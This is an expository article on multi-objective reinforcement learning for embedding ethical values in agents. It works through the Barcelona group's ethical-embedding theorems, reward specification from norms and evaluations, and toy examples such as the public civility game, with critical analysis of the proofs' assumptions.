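# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for embedding ethical values in agents

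## Reinforcement learning with more than one reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning extends this to agents with several rewards. Researchers in machine ethics are interested in it because it lets them give an agent one reward for its task and another for acting ethically. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), most work in the field considers an agent that maximises some non-moral reward under ethical constraints. Since 2020, a group at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA-CSIC) in Barcelona has studied how to add the two rewards so that an agent that maximises the sum will provably act ethically. Their results depend on a few standard definitions.

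### From one reward to a list of rewards

The usual model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action) and a reward, which is a number the agent receives at each step. A policy assigns an action to each state. Later rewards normally count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so a run with rewards r1, r2, r3, ... has the return r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + ... Because chance affects what happens, policies are compared by their expected return, the average over all the runs they might produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

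*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) illustrates this with a toy example called the Public Civility Game. An agent crosses a small grid towards its goal and finds garbage blocking the way. It receives 20 at the goal and −1 at every other step. The returns in the paper fit a discount factor of 0.7, which gives the fastest policy, arriving on the fourth step, a return of −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67.

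The fastest policy throws the garbage at another agent. The game therefore has a second reward, which gives −10 for hitting the other agent (a penalty for breaking a norm) and +10 for putting the garbage in a bin (a bonus for a praiseworthy act). This makes the game a multi-objective MDP, which *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines as an MDP in which each step yields a list of rewards, one for each objective. The states, actions and transitions are unchanged, but a policy now has a vector of expected returns instead of a single one. In the civility game, this vector is (V0, Ve), where V0 is the expected return from the agent's own task and Ve is the expected return from the ethical reward.

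With a single reward, any two policies can be compared by their values from the same starting state. When there are two rewards, one policy may have a higher V0 and the other a higher Ve, and the MDP does not determine which policy is preferable.

### Five policies as points

The first three policies below come from the civility game and keep the paper's names. The half-measure and the dawdler are invented examples of cases that the game lacks. The last three columns give V0 + w·Ve for three values of the weight w.

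| Policy | V0 | Ve | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 3.67 | −0.33 | −5.33 |
| Regimented: hits nobody, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 2.99 |
| Half-measure: uses the bin some of the time | 1.2 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Dawdler: uses the bin, then wastes a step | −0.59 | 2.4 | −0.35 | 0.61 | 1.81 |

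Each policy is a point on a plot with V0 on the horizontal axis and Ve on the vertical axis. The unethical policy lies far to the right and far down. The regimented policy is above and to the left of it, and the ethical policy is further up and to the left. The half-measure lies between the regimented and ethical policies, a little below the straight line joining them. The dawdler is level with the ethical policy but to its left.

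One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The ethical policy dominates the dawdler because the two are equal on Ve and the ethical policy earns more on V0. No policy dominates any of the other four points. They make up the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

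To choose among them, an agent needs a scalarisation, which is a function that turns the vector into a single number. Linear scalarisation multiplies each return by a weight and adds the results. Roijers and colleagues use positive weights that add up to 1. The Barcelona group fix the weight of the individual objective at 1 and vary only the ethical weight w, which is equivalent after dividing both weights by 1 + w.

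The unethical policy has the highest sum until w = 0.24, where 4.67 − 10w falls to 2.27. The regimented policy then has the highest sum until w = 0.7, where 0.59 + 2.4w reaches 2.27, and beyond that the ethical policy does. The half-measure never has the highest sum, and comes closest at w = 0.7, where it scores 1.9 against 2.27. The policies that have the highest sum for at least one set of weights form the convex hull, which here consists of the unethical, regimented and ethical policies. A string pulled tight around the upper right of the cloud of points would touch these three but not the half-measure. (In geometry the term covers the whole outline of a set of points, but Roijers and colleagues note that the multi-objective literature uses it only for the part that is optimal for some weight.) The convex hull can therefore be smaller than the Pareto front, and no weighted sum will select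 a policy that is on the front but not in the hull.

A lexicographic order ranks the objectives instead of weighting them, and a lower objective counts only between options that tie on every higher one. With ethics ranked first, the ethical policy and the dawdler tie for the top at 2.4, which eliminates the other three regardless of their V0. The order then selects the ethical policy, which has the higher individual return.

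In this example, the lexicographic order and a weighted sum with w above 0.7 give the same policy, and the Barcelona research relies on this kind of agreement. Weights in multi-objective work normally express how much somebody cares about each objective, or a market price, as in Roijers and colleagues' example of a mine whose minerals sell at prices that change daily. In the Barcelona work, by contrast, the preference is fixed from the start (ethics first, then the task), and the weight is chosen so that a learner that can only maximise a weighted sum will follow that preference.

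### Why a weighted sum is convenient

One could ask why anybody would bother with a sum when the ranking is what one wants. The reason is that expectation and addition commute. The weighted sum of a policy's expected returns equals the expected return that the same policy earns when the rewards are weighted and added at every step:

V0 + w·Ve = expected value of the discounted sum of (R0 + w·Re)

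R0 is the individual reward and Re is the ethical reward. The designer can combine them beforehand and give the agent a single number at each step, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP.

Other scalarisations lack this property. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon imagine a delivery truck that serves two clients and aims to maximise the smaller of their totals. After one delivery to each client, the totals are 1 and 1, so the smaller total is 1. But each delivery gives 1 to one client and 0 to the other, so taking the smaller number at each step and adding the results gives 0. The truck would learn nothing from rewards combined this way.

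An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Simple algorithms can find such a policy, and the best known is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, which estimates the return from taking that action in that state and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the entry for the action just taken a fraction of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the largest entry for the new state. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these estimates converge to the true values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the fraction shrinks at a suitable rate.

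The convergence proof is important here because a theorem about optimal policies is of little use if the agent never finds one. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023), the thesis that collects the group's early papers, uses only such tabular methods. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network and has more impressive results, but it has no formal guarantee of reaching an optimal policy.

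### Ethical rewards before the proofs

The idea of rewarding ethical conduct predates the proofs. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) proposed reinforcement learning as a general setting for machine ethics, in which the agent has to discover the true ethical reward. In one of the paper's toy dilemmas, the agent does not know whether baking a cake or killing three people is the ethical act, and gives each possibility even odds. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and asking which is ethical carries no penalty. The expected return is 0.5 for baking at once, 1.5 for killing at once and 2 for asking first, so the agent asks. The researchers chose these numbers by hand, and the result depends on them. If asking carried a penalty of more than 0.5, the optimal policy would be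 to kill without asking.

Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted designers not to have to list every ethical rule. They add a reward that depends on how far the agent departs from human behaviour. The agent receives a penalty when it favours an action that people almost never take, and a bonus when it neglects one that people nearly always take. In their main example, a robot crosses a ten-by-ten room to fetch milk, with 16 babies on the floor, five of them crying. There are 48,620 shortest routes, and they earn the same task reward whether or not the robot tramples babies. With the extra reward, the robot learned to go around the quiet babies and soothe the crying ones, and it soothed more than the humans did. However, the "humans" were random walks that followed ethical rules, and Wu and Lin report the best performance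 over different scales of the extra reward without arguing that a given scale will suffice.

*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) has the same gap, though its design is different. Its agent plays Pac-Man and should learn from demonstrations not to eat ghosts, although ghosts earn points. The researchers train one policy for points and another on a reward inferred from the demonstrations, and a third component chooses between the two at every step. A parameter λ sets how much the inferred reward counts in that choice. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower and almost none when it was above 0.22. We would expect a jump like this from the convex hull, since the best option changes only where one policy overtakes another. But Noothigattu and colleagues located the jump by trying values,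 and *MORAL* (2022), which infers the trade-off by asking people questions, points out that the user still has to pick λ by hand.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues made a more general case for several rewards in 2018, arguing that aligning AI with human interests is a multi-objective problem. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) summarise the idea in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, saying that separate rewards for separate aspects of alignment may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single reward. The 2018 paper also warned that when rewards are combined in a weighted sum, what the agent learns depends heavily on the scale of each reward.

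### Designing the environment and not the learner

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar took up this warning in 2021. They knew of no earlier work with weighted sums that could guarantee ethical behaviour. Their own 2020 paper, which simply added a hand-made ethical reward to the individual one, could not guarantee it either. They now wanted a proof that the agent would learn the ethical policy, and a procedure to compute the weight needed for this.

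The approach has two steps. Reward specification turns ethical knowledge into a reward function, which yields a multi-objective MDP. Ethical embedding then turns that into an MDP with the single reward R0 + w·Re, called the ethical environment. Rodríguez Soto illustrates the embedding step with a small example. A fast route earns a reward of 10 but involves throwing garbage at somebody, which has an ethical reward of −1. A slow route earns 5 and includes a trip to the bin, which has an ethical reward of +1. The slow route wins if 5 + w exceeds 10 − w, so we can calculate that w must be above 2.5 without running an experiment.

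The proofs cover only the embedding and take the ethical reward as given. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) prefer to define that reward explicitly from moral philosophy rather than learn it from watching people, because observation captures human habits, which may not be ethical.

The thesis gives several reasons for rebuilding the environment rather than building an agent that puts ethics first. Any basic learner can handle a single reward, but an agent that faces a list of rewards needs a more complicated algorithm. An agent that receives the ethical reward separately might also disregard it. And the designer may have no control over the learning algorithm, because a third party built the agent. The approach borrows from mechanism design, the branch of economics that takes people's preferences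 as they are and arranges incentives so that self-interest leads to a good outcome. The group takes the same approach in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), which constructs an environment for several moral values.

The argument from third parties is the most distinctive of these, but it applies only when one party sets the rewards and another supplies the learner. For example, an operator might run a shared simulator where customers train their own agents. A company that trains its own agent can choose an algorithm that ranks the objectives directly, which leaves only the appeal to simplicity.

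Even with third-party agents, the approach depends on two conditions. First, the agent must maximise the reward it receives from the environment, and an owner who is free to choose the algorithm may also be free to remove the ethical part. Second, the designer must know the agent's individual reward, since the required weight depends on it. Rodríguez Soto describes the approach as robust to agents whose preferences the designer cannot control, which is fair if the designer knows those preferences. If the agent in the civility game secretly valued its own task ten times as much, the threshold would rise from 0.7 to 7, and the agent would learn to throw the garbage in an environment built with a weight of 0.71.

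## Turning a moral value into a reward

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) give a procedure for writing the ethical reward that the ethical weight multiplies. It takes a description of a moral value, such as civility, and assigns a number to every action in every state. That number is the sum of two rewards, one for obeying norms and one for doing good beyond them. They address how to encode a moral theory that somebody has chosen and do not try to settle which theory an agent ought to follow.

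### Duties and good deeds

For a long time, moral philosophers classified actions as obligatory, prohibited or permitted. In 1958, J. O. Urmson objected that some actions fit none of these categories. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades has done more than his duty, because nobody could tell the other soldiers that they should have done the same. Nor could anyone reproach a doctor for failing to go to a plague-ridden city. But "permitted" describes the soldier's action poorly too. Pybus summarises the argument in *Saints and Heroes* (1982), before rejecting it, as saying that such people deserve moral praise and that a classification of actions has to make room for that.

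Philosophers call these acts supererogatory. In Roderick Chisholm's 1963 scheme, they are good to do but not bad to omit. David Heyd's *Supererogation* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects them to a division within morality between duties and ideals. Duties set a minimum that everybody must meet, with clear criteria for whether someone has met it. Ideals such as generosity are open-ended, since a person can always be more generous, and they can be recommended but not strictly required. The Barcelona group follows Heyd on this point and concludes that a moral value needs a normative part for the duties and an evaluative part for the ideals.

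Some philosophers deny that any acts are supererogatory. They argue that if an act is the best one available, the reasons for doing it outweigh all others, and a person who fails to do it is open to blame. Heyd notes that one can read both Kant and the classical utilitarians this way.

### A moral value as a pair

Formally, a moral value is a pair (N, E). N is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or requires one action. E is an evaluation function that scores actions from −1 (strongly demotes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it). For consistency, E must be negative for any action that N prohibits and zero or higher for any action that N requires.

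For civility, N contains one norm, which prohibits throwing the garbage so that it hits the other agent. E is −1 for that action and 1 for putting the garbage in the bin. No norm requires using the bin, and the agent may push the garbage aside if nobody gets hurt.

The same push can be harmless or violent depending on where the other agent stands, so the designer must consider the state as well as the movement. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020), which gives the first version of the definition, attaches an explicit condition to each norm (here, that there is garbage in front of the agent and somebody next to it) and lets the designer choose a separate penalty for each. Evaluations can be any real number. The 2022 version moves the context into the description of the actions and gives every norm the same penalty.

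The 2020 consistency rule covered permissions as well as prohibitions and obligations, so an action that a norm explicitly permitted could not have a negative evaluation. The 2022 rule omits permissions, so an action can be permitted and still blameworthy.

### The two components

Each norm has a penalty function. It gives −1 if the agent performs the prohibited action, or if an obligatory action is available and the agent does something else. Otherwise it gives 0. The rewards are then:

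RN(s, a) = the sum of the penalties for all norms violated by action a in state s

RE(s, a) = max(0, E(a)) if action a is available in state s, and 0 otherwise

Re(s, a) = RN(s, a) + RE(s, a)

RN is the normative component, RE is the evaluative component, and Re is the ethical reward. The table applies the formulas to some actions. The first three come from the civility game and the last two are invented.

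| Action | Norm | E | RN | RE | Re |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | prohibits it | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Pushes the garbage aside, hitting nobody | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | none | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the garbage on a doorstep | none | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walks past a fallen pedestrian it could help | obliges it to help | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

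Without the consistency rule, a prohibited action could have an evaluation of 1. Under these formulas, the bonus would then cancel the penalty, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the action. Permissions don't affect the reward, since nobody can violate one.

Obligations are harder to capture in a reward. The penalty applies only in states where the obligatory action is available, which seems fair because an agent should not lose reward for failing to do the impossible. However, this lets an agent avoid the penalty by taking another street and never coming within reach of the fallen pedestrian. A designer who wants the agent to go and help has to reward helping or write a norm about approaching the pedestrian.

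The doorstep row has an ethical reward of 0 although the action is blameworthy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this so as not to restrict the agent's choices further. It also means the designer has to evaluate only praiseworthy actions. As a result, the agent never receives negative evaluations. If leaving the garbage on a doorstep is the fastest way past it and no norm forbids this, an agent that can't earn praise elsewhere will do it, whatever weight the designer gives the ethical reward.

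This matters more if there are many acts of this kind. Chisholm thought that a scheme that includes good acts nobody has to do should also include bad acts nobody has to avoid. Heyd doubts that the second group contains much of interest, because the examples tend to be trivial, like lingering at a restaurant table while others wait, and a moral system would prohibit anything seriously bad. If Heyd is right, the designer can deal with the important cases by adding norms. However, in the 2022 version each new norm has the same penalty of 1 as the norm against hurting people, so the designer can't give a small wrong a smaller penalty.

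### The public civility game

In the civility game, the two agents cross the grid in opposite directions. At each step, an agent can move forward, left or right or, if garbage lies directly in front of it, push the garbage in one of those directions. A state consists of the positions of the two agents and the garbage. In the 2022 version, only the agent that finds the garbage learns. The other walks towards its goal, but has a 50% chance of standing still at the beginning.

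The individual reward is the same as in the 2021 version. The normative component is −1 for hitting the other agent with the garbage, and the evaluative component is +1 for putting the garbage in the bin. Both are a tenth of their 2021 size, which changes only the scale of the weight.

In the original 2020 game both agents learned, and the researchers trained them with Q-learning 300 times under each of three rewards. With the individual reward alone, somebody got hurt in 63% of episodes and the garbage ended up in a bin in 13%. Adding a penalty for hitting people stopped the injuries. The agents then put the garbage in a bin 45% of the time and at the side of the street just as often, because they had no reason to prefer one to the other. With a further bonus for using the bin, they put it there every time. The average trip took 3.68 steps with the individual reward, 4.05 with the penalty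 and 4.08 with both the penalty and the bonus, so almost all of the delay came from avoiding injuries.

### Ethical policies and the soundness theorem

A reward function is only useful here if maximising it leads to the conduct that the designer had in mind. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call an agent's behaviour ethical if it complies with every norm and is as praiseworthy as possible. To express this in terms of returns, let VN be a policy's expected return from the normative component and VE its expected return from the evaluative component, so that Ve = VN + VE. A policy is ethical if

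VN = 0 and VE = the highest evaluative return that any policy can earn.

Because later rewards count for less, meeting the second requirement depends partly on speed. With a discount factor of 0.7, an agent that puts the garbage in the bin one step later than necessary earns only 70% of the available praise, so its policy is not ethical in this sense.

The soundness theorem states that if an environment has at least one ethical policy, then every policy that maximises Ve is ethical. Let M be the highest evaluative return that any policy can earn. VN is never above 0, because the normative component contains only penalties, and VE is never above M, so their sum Ve is never above M. An ethical policy has VN = 0 and VE = M, so if one exists, every optimal policy must have a Ve of M. A policy with a VN below 0 would need a VE above M to reach that total, so every optimal policy has VN = 0 and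 VE = M, and is therefore ethical.

The civility game meets the condition, because taking the garbage to the bin earns all the available praise and hurts nobody.

The proof does not depend on the size of the penalties or the bonuses. The researchers add the two components without weights because they read the ethics literature as treating them as equally important. But as long as an ethical policy exists, changing the components' relative size, for example by making every penalty five times larger or smaller, does not change which policies are optimal.

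### When no policy is ethical

Some environments have no ethical policy. The 2020 paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues gives the simplest case, an environment with one state and one action, which violates a norm. The agent cannot avoid the violation, so excluding this case seems reasonable.

The condition also excludes environments in which the agent could easily obey every norm. Suppose that an agent finds two pieces of garbage and that the only bin stands on a lawn. One norm prohibits stepping onto the lawn. Each piece of garbage in the bin earns 1, and there is nothing else to earn praise for. Ignoring the discount for a moment, the agent's two main options are:

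| Policy | VN | VE | Ve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays off the lawn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steps onto the lawn and uses the bin twice | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Neither policy is ethical, because the first earns less praise than is possible and the second breaks a norm. The theorem therefore does not apply, and an agent that maximises Ve will step onto the lawn. Increasing the ethical weight does not help, because it multiplies both the penalty and the praise, which widens the gap between the two policies from 1 to w.

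The outcome now depends on the relative size of penalties and bonuses, which made no difference in the proof, and on timing. With a discount factor of 0.7, suppose the agent can step onto the lawn at the first step and then use the bin at the second and third. Its ethical return for doing so is −1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 0.19, so it breaks the norm. If the bin is one step further away, the return would be −1 + 0.49 + 0.343 = −0.167, so the agent stays off the lawn, even though the extra step has no obvious moral significance.

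Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues justify the existence condition with the principle that "ought" implies "can", so if we want an agent to behave ethically, it must be able to. They admit that their definition of ethical behaviour may seem too restrictive, but consider it necessary for a guarantee, much as game theory assumes that rational agents maximise their utility. They also set aside genuine moral dilemmas by assuming that a value contains no contradictory norms. They adopt the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a true dilemma has good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a human would.

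None of this addresses the lawn case, which involves only one norm, so there is no contradiction and the agent can comply by doing nothing. Most people would say that it should leave the garbage where it is, or at least that leaving it isn't wrong. The comparison with game theory doesn't help much either, because a finite set of options always contains one with the highest utility, whereas an ethical policy may not exist.

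Another problem with the appeal to "ought implies can" is that the existence condition applies the principle to both duties and ideals, because an agent counts as ethical only if it also earns the highest possible praise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle applies to duties, but ideals are not subject to it in the same way. The researchers introduced the evaluative part to make room for acts that are good but optional, but their definition of ethical behaviour makes these acts mandatory, so in practice they side with Urmson's opponents.

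Requiring good deeds may be defensible for a machine. Philosophers who consider heroic acts optional often point to the sacrifice involved and to people's freedom to pursue their own lives, and neither reason obviously applies to a program that moves garbage. But every detour delays the owner's work, and the owner might reasonably want an agent that always obeys the norms and does good deeds only when they cause little delay. The definition does not count such an agent as ethical.

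The assumption that norms do not contradict each other also does not rule out genuine dilemmas. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It must not push anybody off the bridge, and it must rescue people who fall into the water, who will otherwise soon drown. The robot can usually fulfil both duties. They conflict only when somebody is standing on the bridge between the robot and a drowning person. A designer could not discover this conflict by checking the list of norms, because it depends on where people are.

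Dargasz argues that morality may well require the rescue in this situation, even at the risk of pushing someone into the water. If so, the options are not equally good, Russell's argument does not apply, and the reward can easily be higher for the wrong one. Dargasz suggests an intuitively plausible reward of −1 for pushing a person into the water and +1 once everybody has been rescued. If the robot had to push someone in first and then rescued everyone, the later +1 would be discounted to less than 1, so the total would be negative and the robot would get a higher return by letting the person drown.

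We could fix cases like the lawn by calling a policy ethical if it earns the most praise possible without violating any norm. In a finite environment, such a policy exists whenever full compliance is possible. However, adding RN and RE would no longer be enough to find it. In the undiscounted lawn example, the penalty would have to be larger than 2. In general, the designer would need a weight that puts norms ahead of praise, just as the ethical weight puts ethics ahead of the agent's own task.

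A designer who keeps the original definition can at least test whether any policy satisfies it. By the argument in the proof, an ethical policy exists exactly when the highest possible Ve equals the highest possible VE. Each maximum is the optimal return of an ordinary single-reward MDP, so in a small environment a standard algorithm can compute both before any agent is trained. The two are equal in the civility game. In the undiscounted lawn example, the highest VE is 2 and the highest Ve is 1, so no ethical policy exists.

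## Why a large enough ethical weight exists

An environment that has an ethical policy often has several. In the civility game, the dawdler and the policy named "ethical" are both ethical, but the dawdler wastes a step on the way to its goal, so the agent's owner would prefer the other one. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical-optimal if it is ethical and no other ethical policy has a higher individual return. Several policies can be ethical-optimal, but they all have the same return vector, written (V0\*, Ve\*) below. In the civility game it is (0.59, 2.4).

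The embedding problem is to find a weight w such that every optimal policy for the reward R0 + w·Re is ethical-optimal. This must hold for every optimal policy because a learner may settle on any of them. At w = 0.7, the regimented policy and the ethical policy tie at 2.27, so the agent could learn to ignore the bin. A weight of 0.7 therefore does not solve the problem, but any higher weight does. The sum must also include the individual reward, because an agent that received only the ethical reward would have no reason to prefer the ethical policy to the dawdler.

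*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* first posed the problem with separate weights for the normative and evaluative components. Its existence theorem shows that the two weights can be equal, so the designer needs to find only one number.

### The proof for two objectives

Take a fixed starting state and compare the ethical-optimal policy with some less ethical policy, whose returns are V0 and Ve, with Ve below Ve\*. The ethical-optimal policy has the higher weighted sum if

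V0\* + w·Ve\* > V0 + w·Ve

which rearranges to

w > (V0 − V0\*) / (Ve\* − Ve)

The numerator is what the less ethical policy gains on the agent's own task, and the denominator is what it loses in ethical return. The denominator is always positive because the policy is less ethical. If the policy gains nothing on the task, the ratio is zero or negative, so any positive weight is large enough.

| Less ethical policy | Individual gain | Ethical loss | w must exceed |
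|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.08 | 12.4 | 0.33 |
| Regimented | 1.68 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| Half-measure | 0.61 | 1.4 | 0.44 |

The unethical policy has the highest individual return, but it loses so much ethical return that an ethical weight of 0.33 is enough to stop the agent from preferring it. The regimented policy needs the largest weight to rule out, and so sets the threshold, because it loses the least ethical return for each unit of individual return gained.

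If there is a largest ratio, any weight above it makes the ethical policy score higher than every less ethical one. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so an environment with 10 states and 3 actions in each has 3^10 = 59,049 deterministic policies. Real environments have far more, but if the numbers of states and actions are finite, so is the number of policies, and therefore one of the ratios must be the largest.

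The remaining policies have the same ethical return as the ethical-optimal one, so the weight does not affect how they compare with it. By the soundness theorem they are also ethical, so none has an individual return above V0\*. Every optimal deterministic policy is therefore ethical-optimal.

The proof needs one more step for policies that choose actions at random, since there are infinitely many of them. The return vector of a randomised policy is an average of the return vectors of deterministic policies. Its weighted sum can be the highest possible only if every deterministic policy in that average also has the highest sum. We have just seen that all such deterministic policies have the vector (V0\*, Ve\*), so a randomised policy with the highest sum has that vector too.

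The argument needs the assumption that an ethical policy exists only to show that the resulting policy is ethical. If no ethical policy exists, a large enough weight still makes the agent maximise Ve first and V0 second. In the undiscounted lawn example, the agent would then step onto the lawn by the quickest route.

### Three published versions

The group's 2021 conference paper sketches the proof, and *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, gives it in full. If an unethical policy is optimal for the current weight, raising the weight far enough makes it worse than an ethical policy, and raising it further never reverses this. The proof then takes the largest increase that any unethical policy needs, which exists because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

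The 2022 proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues is more geometric. They give the individual and ethical objectives the weights 1 − w and w, and plot each policy's weighted sum as w goes from 0 to 1. Each policy becomes a straight line that starts at its individual return, V0, and ends at its ethical return, Ve. A less ethical policy with a higher individual return starts above the ethical-optimal line and ends below it, so they cross exactly once. For any w beyond the last crossing, the ethical-optimal line is the highest.

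This is the ratio argument with the two weights scaled to sum to 1. A policy with individual gain g and ethical loss l crosses the ethical-optimal line at w = g/(g + l). For the regimented policy this is 1.68/4.08, or about 0.41, which leaves 0.59 for the individual objective. Dividing 0.41 by 0.59 gives the earlier ratio of 0.7. The proof uses the policy with the greatest crossing point without giving a reason why a greatest one exists. One exists because the theorem covers only finite MDPs.

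A 2023 workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, prints the ratio as an explicit formula. In the notation used here, it is

w = max over s and ρ of [V0(ρ, s) − V0(π, s)] / [Ve(π, s) − Ve(ρ, s)] + ε

where π is any policy with the highest ethical return, ρ ranges over the policies that lack it, s ranges over all states and ε is a small positive number. The returns are those that a policy earns when it starts from s.

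As printed, the formula can divide by zero. It includes any policy ρ that falls short ethically in at least one state, but then compares ρ with π in every state, including those where their ethical returns are equal. This happens in the civility game once the agent has passed the garbage. It has no ethical reward left to gain or lose, so the ethical and unethical policies have the same ethical return from there on and the denominator is 0. The formula also allows π to be the dawdler. If the dawdler wastes its step after passing the garbage, the numerator there is positive and the formula yields no finite weight.

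Two changes repair it. The first is to choose a π that is lexicographically optimal in every state, meaning that from each state it earns the highest possible ethical return and, among the policies that do so, the highest individual return. Such a policy always exists in a finite MDP, because removing the actions in each state that lower the best ethical return still attainable leaves an ordinary MDP with the reward R0, which has a policy that is optimal from every state.

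The second change is to compare π, in each state, only with policies whose ethical return is strictly lower in that state. The full 2021 proof already did this, since it used a state in which the unethical policy does strictly worse. All the denominators are now positive, and there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, so the maximum exists. Where a policy ties with π ethically, π is at least as good on the individual objective, so its weighted return is at least as high for any weight.

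So the theorem still holds, and the error would affect only someone who programmed the formula literally. The workshop paper computes weights by another method and uses the two-objective case mainly as the first step of an induction to any number of ranked values. Taking the maximum over all states may give a larger weight than the starting state requires, but only because of states that the ethical-optimal policy never reaches from the start. A designer may still care about those states, for example if someone could put the agent down in the middle of the street.

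### Two objections to weighted sums

People who work with several objectives tend to distrust weighted sums, with good reason. In *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, a paper on robot motion planning, Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) repeat the standard complaint that a weighted sum misses the parts of the Pareto front that curve inwards, just as it misses the half-measure in the civility game.

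The complaint is correct but doesn't affect the embedding problem. The ethical-optimal vector cannot lie in such a dent, because no policy has a higher ethical return and none with the same ethical return is further to the right. It is therefore a corner at the very top of the hull. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state as a corollary of their theorem that, in a finite environment, the convex hull contains every policy that is optimal for some lexicographic order. Weighted sums would be a real problem for a designer who wanted a compromise such as the half-measure, but the group's definition of ethical behaviour never requires one.

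Another objection is that no single number can represent a lexicographic order, which seems to contradict the theorem. Razzaq and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous costs, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) traces the impossibility to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then some lottery between p and r is exactly as good as q.

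Lexicographic preferences violate the axiom. Let p be the ethical policy, q the dawdler and r the regimented policy. A lottery between p and r that gives r any chance has an ethical return below 2.4, so it is worse than q. If r has no chance, the lottery is just p, which is better than q. So no lottery between p and r is exactly as good as q. But under a weighted sum with a weight large enough to rank q between p and r, some lottery between them is always exactly as good as q.

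The two results are compatible because they concern different things. Shakerinava and colleagues ask for a number that reproduces the whole ranking, including all comparisons between lotteries. The embedding problem only asks that the right policy come first. The difference is visible in the civility game with a weight of 0.71:

| Place | Lexicographic order | Weighted sum with w = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
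| 1 | Ethical | Ethical (2.29) |
| 2 | Dawdler | Regimented (2.27) |
| 3 | Half-measure | Half-measure (1.91) |
| 4 | Regimented | Dawdler (1.11) |
| 5 | Unethical | Unethical (−2.43) |

The ranking puts the right policy first, but it has the regimented policy and the dawdler in the wrong order. A weight of 1.3 would order these five policies correctly, although no weight could correctly order all the lotteries between them. The error doesn't affect an agent that finds the optimal policy, but an agent that ends up with the second-ranked one will ignore the bin when it should only have been slow.

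### When no finite weight works

Suppose that an agent makes a single decision. It chooses an angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, and receives cos θ for its own task and sin θ for acting ethically. The attainable returns form a quarter circle, and the ethical-optimal choice is 90 degrees, at the top. The weighted sum is

cos θ + w·sin θ

and it is highest where its derivative, −sin θ + w·cos θ, is zero, which means where tan θ = w. The tangent grows without limit as θ approaches 90 degrees, so each finite weight selects a point a little short of the top. With w = 7, the agent chooses about 82 degrees and earns 0.990 instead of 1, a shortfall of about 1%. With w = 100, the shortfall is 0.005%.

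The proof breaks down because the ratios have no largest value. Choosing 80 degrees instead of 90 gains 0.174 on the task and loses 0.015 ethically, so w would have to exceed 11. For 89 degrees, w would have to exceed 114, and the ratio keeps growing as the angle approaches 90.

Having infinitely many options does not by itself cause this. If the attainable returns formed a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), every ratio would be 1 and any weight above 1 would work. The circle, however, becomes flat at the top, so gaining the last bit of ethical return requires giving up more and more individual return per unit. The hull of a finite MDP always has straight edges, even when we include randomised policies, so the edge leading to the top has a definite slope.

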